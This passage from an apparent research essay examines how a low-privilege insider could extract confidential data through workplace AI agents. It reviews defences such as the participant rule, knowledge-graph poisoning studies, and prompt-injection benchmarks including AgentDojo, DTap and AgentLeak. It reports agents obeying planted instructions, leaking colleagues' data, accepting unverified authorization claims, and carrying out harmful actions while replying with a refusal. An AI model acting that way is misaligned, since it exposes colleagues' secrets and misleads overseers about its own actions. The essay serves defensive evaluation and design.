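SEAgent is a poor fit for a low-privilege insider because it assigns labels to tools, so the tool that reads a company's general channel has the same label whether a message came from the finance manager or the contractor. If the company marks the tool as untrusted, the agent can't act on the manager's requests, and if it marks the tool as trusted, the agent can also act on the contractor's text. The privacy label is similarly limited because it separates personal data from general data but doesn't record which colleagues may read the data. However, SEAgent can stop an agent from changing a record or granting a role, which the participant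 rule does not attempt.

### Lost answers, wrong permissions and deliberate sharing

The participant rule can make answers less useful, because each person added to a conversation can only shrink what the agent may use. If each of 20 people could read a random 90% of a company's documents, the agent could use only about 12% of them in front of the whole group (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Real permissions are not random, and people on the same team can usually open the same files. The loss would probably be small in a team's own channel and severe in one that the whole company reads.

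Some of those lost answers are the leaks that the rule exists to prevent, and an agent could send the rest privately to the person who asked. Some evidence also suggests that checking permissions first can improve search results. Liu generated 10,000 synthetic conversation histories and measured how often the search found relevant information that everyone present was allowed to see. The top five results included 97% of that information with the audience check and 67% without it, because forbidden items had been taking up places. The check also reduced the share of prompts containing something forbidden from 82% to zero.

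But that test counted only information the people present were entitled to, so it does not show how often they would have missed the rest. A defence that blocks everything would also have a perfect record on leaks. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore recommends testing each forbidden use of information alongside a permitted use that the task requires. A company considering the participant rule would need results from such a test.

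Another objection is that permissions in real companies are often wrong. If someone has left the salary file open to all staff by mistake, everyone's permissions include it and the agent may post it in the general channel. Conversely, if one person is mistakenly left off a document's permission list, the agent can't use the document for any group that includes that person. Kolhe accepts that inaccurate permissions produce wrong answers and recommends reviewing permissions continuously. Bhatt and colleagues leave both wrong and changing permissions to future work.

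The contractor could already open the misfiled document himself, but he might never have found it, and an agent that searches everything removes that accidental protection. The rule is still an improvement on an agent that ignores the audience, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for fixing the permissions.

Users also sometimes want to share information from a file the recipient can't open. A finance manager may want to tell a contractor his own day rate, for example. Bhatt and colleagues would let her consent to using such a file if she reviews each draft, but an agent that sends messages by itself would have to leave the file out.

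A consent request that names a file and a recipient is easier to judge than a draft with a figure hidden in it. But once the manager agrees, the model receives the whole file, including everyone else's pay, which the guarantee no longer protects. The contractor's message could then influence what goes into the reply. People also tire of confirming requests, as Costa and colleagues warn. A narrower permission would be safer, such as the grant in Liu's design, which covers one item and a named group of people and does not extend to summaries of that item. The manager could then release one line of the file, if the company stores its pay records as separate items.

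### False information that everyone may read

The participant rule restricts who may read information, as Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule does, but it has no equivalent of Biba's integrity rule. If Carol can edit document 3, she can put a false account number in it. The agent may then use that number in a reply to all three participants, because they may all read the document. Liu acknowledges that the audience rule's effect on planted content is "not an integrity guarantee".

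*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies what AI agents do with false records in a code knowledge graph, a database of the functions and packages in a company's software and the connections between them. The graph had about 42 million entries, and agents queried it to answer developers' questions. False entries led an agent to conclude, for example, that the software had a security check that did not exist. The false entries contained no instructions, and the agent's reasoning would have been sound if the data had been true.

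The researchers then gave the same kind of false data to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When asked directly whether the software was protected, the models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid runs, although a few answers came with reservations. When the request was an open-ended analysis of the software's security, the acceptance rates were between 3% and 55% for the three models tested. The models also rejected crude forgeries. The 100% figure therefore applies to plausible data and a direct question. The study did not compare the models with human analysts, who might have believed the same records.

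The insider in this study needs permission to write to the graph database, not just to post messages. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined, however, all agent connections shared one database login with no per-user permissions. Anyone who could log in to the agent's connection could change the graph. A developer might therefore have had this power without anyone deciding to grant it, though a contractor with only a Slack account would not.

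The results therefore don't measure how likely a text-only insider is to succeed. They are still relevant wherever he can edit something that agents treat as a record, such as a supplier list or a wiki page. The participant rule would not help in either case, because everyone involved is allowed to read the false entry and no secret leaves the company.

Making the agents' connection read-only blocked the direct way to corrupt the graph, but someone could still corrupt it through the process that imports its data. Standing instructions telling the models to distrust tool results had no effect. Giving the agents another tool, which searched the source code itself, reduced the share of runs in which they simply trusted the graph from 100% to between 0% and 25%, in about ten runs for each of three models. To fool an agent with both tools, an insider would also have to falsify the source code,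 and other developers normally review changes to that code.

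## Whether standard red-teaming tests for this attacker

A company can test whether its agent would give a contractor the salary file by having someone try to get it. Security teams call this red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Researchers have built shared tests for AI agents, and AI developers publish scores for their new models. These scores help the company only if the simulated attacker has roughly the contractor's access, knowledge and aims.

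### AgentDojo, and a better set of attacks

The FIDES and SEAgent defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark released by ETH Zurich in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. In each run, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads along the way contains instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

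In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST, ran AgentDojo on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate when the test uses only old attacks.

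The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. An insider's detailed knowledge of the workplace may therefore be less of an advantage than it seems, at least against a model this vulnerable.

CAISI also tried five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The same may be true of SwarmLeak's scenarios.

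### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

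Each participant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email or a code comment. Participants could read the whole conversation between the user and the agent up to that point, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know this much and describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. It is doubtful that this bound holds for an insider, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. A contractor who has read the salary figures in a shared folder is more likely to lose his job if the assistant then tells the manager what it did, but he still knows the figures.

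The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try something, look at the agent's response and submit only what they thought had worked. They submitted about 68,000 of their attempts, and 13% of those succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts. Neither rate applies to an insider, who can't rehearse hundreds of times on the company's agent without colleagues noticing.

The results are also limited because every harmful action tested was "clearly undesirable from the user's perspective", such as marking an urgent contract email as read. An insider may want an action that looks like ordinary teamwork. In one of its two failures on planted text in APEX-Harm, Claude Opus 5 saved a finished valuation in a folder that an unauthorised coworker could open.

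### DecodingTrust-Agent

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, criticise AgentDojo for using static settings and simply appending its attacks to tool outputs. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Slack, Google Workspace and Salesforce, in which an agent's actions change what it finds later. An automated attacker refined its attacks against a stand-in agent, and people reviewed the results. The benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, with goals taken partly from company policies and regulations.

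DTap comes closer to testing for the contractor than AgentDojo or the competition does. In some of its tasks, the user is honest and the attacker is a hidden third party. In others, the user is the attacker and may turn the agent against other users. These setups match the insider's two routes of attack fairly well, and an attacking user can also plant text.

In its headline results, even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the tasks, and agents built with Google's development kit did so in 56% of the tasks with a third-party attacker. But the third party could sometimes rewrite a tool's description or alter a skill (a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads). Agents obeyed text in those places more often than text in the messages and documents they read, so the headline rates probably overstate what someone who can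 only post messages would achieve.

The automated attacker also had more than 200 strategies and received feedback after each failure, while most of the bank insiders Randazzo and colleagues studied needed only ordinary commands. But an insider does most of his writing in email, messaging and calendars, and Chen and colleagues found agents more vulnerable there than in payment services.

Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out the harmful action and then replied with a refusal. A tester who read only the reply would have recorded a successful defence.

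### The tests side by side

APEX-Harm and SwarmLeak are research projects of 2026 rather than established tests, but they show what a closer match looks like.

| | AgentDojo, as CAISI used it | March 2026 competition | DTap | APEX-Harm, text only | SwarmLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Controls some data the agent reads | Controls part of one item the agent reads | A third party, or the user | Can write in the workspace | A colleague in the chat |
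| What he knows | Similar tasks, in the new attacks | The conversation so far and the exact action wanted | How a stand-in agent responds | A few key terms from the user's request | What kinds of information he wants |
| Where his text goes | Emails, files and other data | One fixed place | Messages, documents, tools, skills or the request itself | Files, chat, email or calendar | The chat |
| How many turns he has | One attempt, or 25 in one experiment | One turn per attempt, with many attempts | One run of many steps, prepared in advance | One run per attack | A whole conversation |
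| Whose authority the agent uses | The user's | The user's | The user's, who may be the attacker | The user's | Its own |
| Does disclosure to a coworker count? | Only if the planted task calls for it | Only if the scenario calls for it | Only if the attacker's goal calls for it | Yes | Yes |

The competition's participants knew more about the session than the contractor does. He doesn't know when the finance manager will ask her assistant for help, or how she will word the request. The organisers also put the planted text in the last material the agent received, where the agent could hardly miss it. In APEX-Harm, by contrast, agents missed planted text in about a tenth of the text-only runs.

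This advantage may not distort the results much. CAISI's attacks succeeded in settings they were not written for, and APEX-Harm's attacks worked nearly as well without their key terms.

The contractor also knows things that a stranger in a competition doesn't, such as which requests are routine, which spreadsheet people update without asking and whose word nobody questions. This lets him make requests that an honest colleague might make. APEX-Harm's key terms cover a project's vocabulary but little of this knowledge, and none of the tests in the table measures how much it helps an attacker.

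Competitors made nearly 600 attempts each on average, at no risk. The contractor gets far fewer, but he can spread them over months and learn from the agent's earlier answers. Dziemian and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt over several turns. CAISI's 25 repetitions measure persistence, but not learning between attempts.

The last row of the table probably matters most. The data-theft tasks that CAISI added to AgentDojo involve sending files to an unknown or untrusted recipient. An agent could learn to refuse all such tasks and still leak information to coworkers, as several did in APEX-Harm.

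### An insider between two categories

The way researchers classify attackers can also leave out the contractor. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses three levels. At A0 there is no attacker. A "weak adversary" (A1) has no direct access to the system and influences it through web pages, documents and other outside content. A "strong adversary" (A2) controls some component, such as a tool or one of the agents, and this level includes "malicious insiders with legitimate credentials".

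The contractor has legitimate credentials, but they only let him write and ask questions. If a tester puts him in A2, the test includes control of tools he could never access, and the company may spend its money protecting those tools. Putting him in A1 treats him as an outsider whose document the agent reads, so the test leaves out what his login allows, such as questioning the team agent and reading its reply in the channel.

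AgentLeak defines a leak more broadly than most, counting any sensitive item that the task did not require, even if it appears only in messages between agents or in their shared memory. Across 4,979 runs with five models, all now old, teams of agents leaked in 27% of their final answers and 69% of their messages to one another. In about 42% of the team runs, the leak appeared only in the internal channels. An auditor who checked only final answers would therefore have missed roughly three fifths of the team runs with a leak.

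That definition depends on what a task needs and which channel the data enters, not on which employee is allowed to read it. The contractor usually can't see what agents send each other, so the 69% figure doesn't measure his chance of getting the salary file. He can exploit the internal leaks when an agent writes its working material somewhere he can look, such as his own ticket in the ServiceNow demonstration.

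### What developers publish about their models

AI developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) introduces prompt injection with the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so he doesn't need to choose a victim. An insider, by contrast, has one workplace, a few colleagues and a particular file in mind.

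Anthropic measures robustness by how often an attacker can get the model to follow a planted instruction in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. These categories describe the agent's work but don't specify whether the attacker is a coworker, what he is already allowed to read or who receives the data. The tests also include a safeguard from Anthropic's own products, a classifier that can pass a suspicious request to an older model. A company that builds its agent differently may therefore get different results.

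A finding elsewhere in the card is closer to the contractor's situation. In an audit of general behaviour, the model accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5". A contractor makes such a claim when he tells the team agent that finance has cleared him to see the pay figures. Anthropic reports the audit finding under alignment, so a security team that looked up only the injection scores would miss it.

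OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on prompt injection, with no subheadings for different attackers. The section before it covers jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its rules. An ordinary question about salaries is not clearly a prompt injection or a jailbreak. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October scores for a related model as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. These scores are not broken down by who planted the text or who would have received the data.

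Google has published less. A March 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" relative to earlier models in Gemini 3's model card, but gave no absolute success rates for different uses. A company could not work out from that how often any attacker would succeed, let alone a coworker.

In November, Anthropic issued a system card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI issued its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The September and October scores therefore describe older models that a company may already have replaced. They are useful for choosing between models of that generation, but they don't measure how often a model would show one employee's file to another.

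### A month inside a company's Slack

Red teams can also work inside a real workplace. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster for the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports a month-long red-team test of two agents that employees were already using. One helped with IT and security, and the other helped developers. Together, they were connected to email, Jira, GitHub, Zoom and internal documents.

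The testers found that the agents acted through service accounts with too many permissions instead of being limited to the permissions of the person asking. In Slack threads with several participants, an agent disclosed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub continued after a user disconnected it. The testers also obtained part of a service account's credentials and got an agent to post a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read.

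One would expect these failures from a team agent with its own accounts, and these agents were in daily use. An outsider could not have seen the Gmail and Zoom leaks, because only people in the thread could read the answers. The partial credential leak depends more on whether the agent's design lets the model read stored credentials, which Claude Tag's does not.

DEF CON has published only an abstract for the poster, which gives no success rates, failed attempts or details of the testers' own permissions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a contractor could have done the same or how hard the testers had to work. The poster is still more persuasive evidence that red-teaming can cover this attacker than any benchmark score, because the testers examined the company's actual accounts and connections. A model developer can't do that in advance, because each customer chooses which files the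 agent may open.

### How much leaks when nobody attacks

An agent that gives the contractor a secret in a red-team exercise might have given it to him anyway. To find out how much the attack contributed, testers need to run the same tasks without it.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran such a test in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how they gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or handling a refund. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every model ten times on every task, making 720 runs in all. Another model played the user and judged the results against 5 to 15 specific criteria per task.

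Two of the tasks are close to the salary example. In one, an agent uses predecessors' files to welcome new employees, and those files contain passwords and health information as well as handover notes. In the other, an agent with access to salary details and payroll files prepares emails, summaries and calendar invitations for new staff. In both, the agent fails if it discloses sensitive information to a coworker, even though nobody is trying to make it do so.

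This table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's runs | Singapore's tasks, Korea's runs | Korea's tasks, Singapore's runs | Korea's tasks, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The figures are low partly because a run fails if it misses a single criterion. The models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria. The strict standard is reasonable for secrets, since one exposed password is enough to cause harm. In a task about a delayed delivery, models A and C met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe.

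Model B's results on Singapore's tasks show how much scores depend on the way a test is built. The model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but the share that were also fully correct fell from 58% in Singapore's runs to 35% in Korea's, even though the institutes had designed the tasks together and used the same models. A company comparing scores from two vendors' separate tests should expect at least as much variation.

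Baek and colleagues also record how often a safety criterion could not apply because the agent never reached the relevant step. When Korea ran its own tasks on model C, this happened for 19% of the criteria. Like the exposure rate in an attack test, this figure helps to distinguish cases where the agent acted safely from cases where it never faced the risk.

The institutes' overall rates combine leaks to customers, business partners, the public and colleagues, so they don't provide a baseline for the contractor. CI-Work is a closer guide because it counted colleagues separately. In its tests, GPT-5 disclosed 18% of the sensitive items to colleagues at the same level. If an agent like that posts its answers in a channel, a contractor who reads the channel may learn a lot without doing anything a red team would recognise as an attack.

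### Whether it matters who wrote the text

One could argue that special tests for insiders are unnecessary. The same text should work equally well whether a stranger or a colleague planted it, which fits Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof. In the competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that the setting matters less than one might think. If developers trained a model to ignore all planted instructions, it would ignore those from insiders too.

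Developers have made progress against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The argument is good when the text and its location are identical. But workplace products often give the model an author's name along with a message, and the model may give more weight to text from a named colleague on the project than to text from an unknown website. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents resist text from messages and documents better than text in tools because they treat messages and documents as more external. They did not compare text from different authors. Testers could do so by planting the same harmless marker instruction under a colleague's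 name and a stranger's.

The argument fails for the parts of the table that cover authority and disclosure. Even perfect resistance to planted text would not stop Dern's marketer, who asks Claude for the figures directly. When an insider does plant text, the request may look harmless, and practice at spotting suspicious instructions won't help the model determine who can open a shared folder.

Opus 5's results fit this. It did what the attacker wanted in two of APEX-Harm's 30 text-only runs (7%), with one attempt each, compared with 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, and the tests differ in many other ways. But a test for leaks to outsiders would not have counted the shared-folder failure.

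A bad score on a standard test is therefore more informative about insiders than a good one. An agent that obeys strangers' text will probably obey a colleague's, which is reason enough to deny it access to the salary file. An agent that passes still needs a test with two accounts, only one of which has permission to open a protected file. The testers should count a leak whenever the other account can read what was in the file. DTap's imitations of Slack and Google Workspace could probably support this test, but the company would still have to repeat it with its own agent and permissions, because the outcome depends on those permissions.
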